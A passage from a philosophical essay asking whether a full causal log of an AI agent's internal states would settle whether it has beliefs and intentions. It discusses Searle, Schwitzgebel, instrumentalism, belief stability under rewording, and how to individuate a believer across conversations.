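If engineers completed Chalmers's log for a coding agent, recording everything it represents or aims at and what each of these states causes, they would be able to tell whether the agent keeps the same goal when a user rewords a request, and whether its written plan guides its work or only accompanies it. With a similar log for Gemini, they could tell whether it took itself to be Qwen or was playing along. Better methods could settle disagreements over these questions because they are disagreements about evidence.

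The log would not settle whether the agent has beliefs, because philosophers disagree about what belief is. Searle could read all of it and say that its entries mean something only to the engineers. *AI Wellbeing* discusses Eric Schwitzgebel's view that believing something includes being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so a system that could not be conscious would be at best a borderline believer. The log would not change Schwitzgebel's mind unless it also recorded consciousness. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept every causal claim and still deny that any of the states is an intention. An instrumentalist might have been willing to ascribe beliefs to the agent before anyone started the log.

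Disputes about stability involve both kinds of disagreement. We could learn from the log how often a model's apparent belief changes when someone rewords a question, but not how much change is compatible with believing something. People's answers also vary with wording, and we do not conclude that they have no opinions. Few people would say that a model had a belief about the 9.15 train if it changed its answer whenever a customer added "please", but most would treat one such change in a thousand conversations as a mistake.

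The log would also help to decide which system is the agent. If Robin's notes carry Asha's news into Ben's conversation and change the advice he gets, the larger system has used what it learned in one conversation to act in another, which is a reason to treat it as a single believer. If the conversations share only the model's weights, it makes more sense to look for a separate believer in each.
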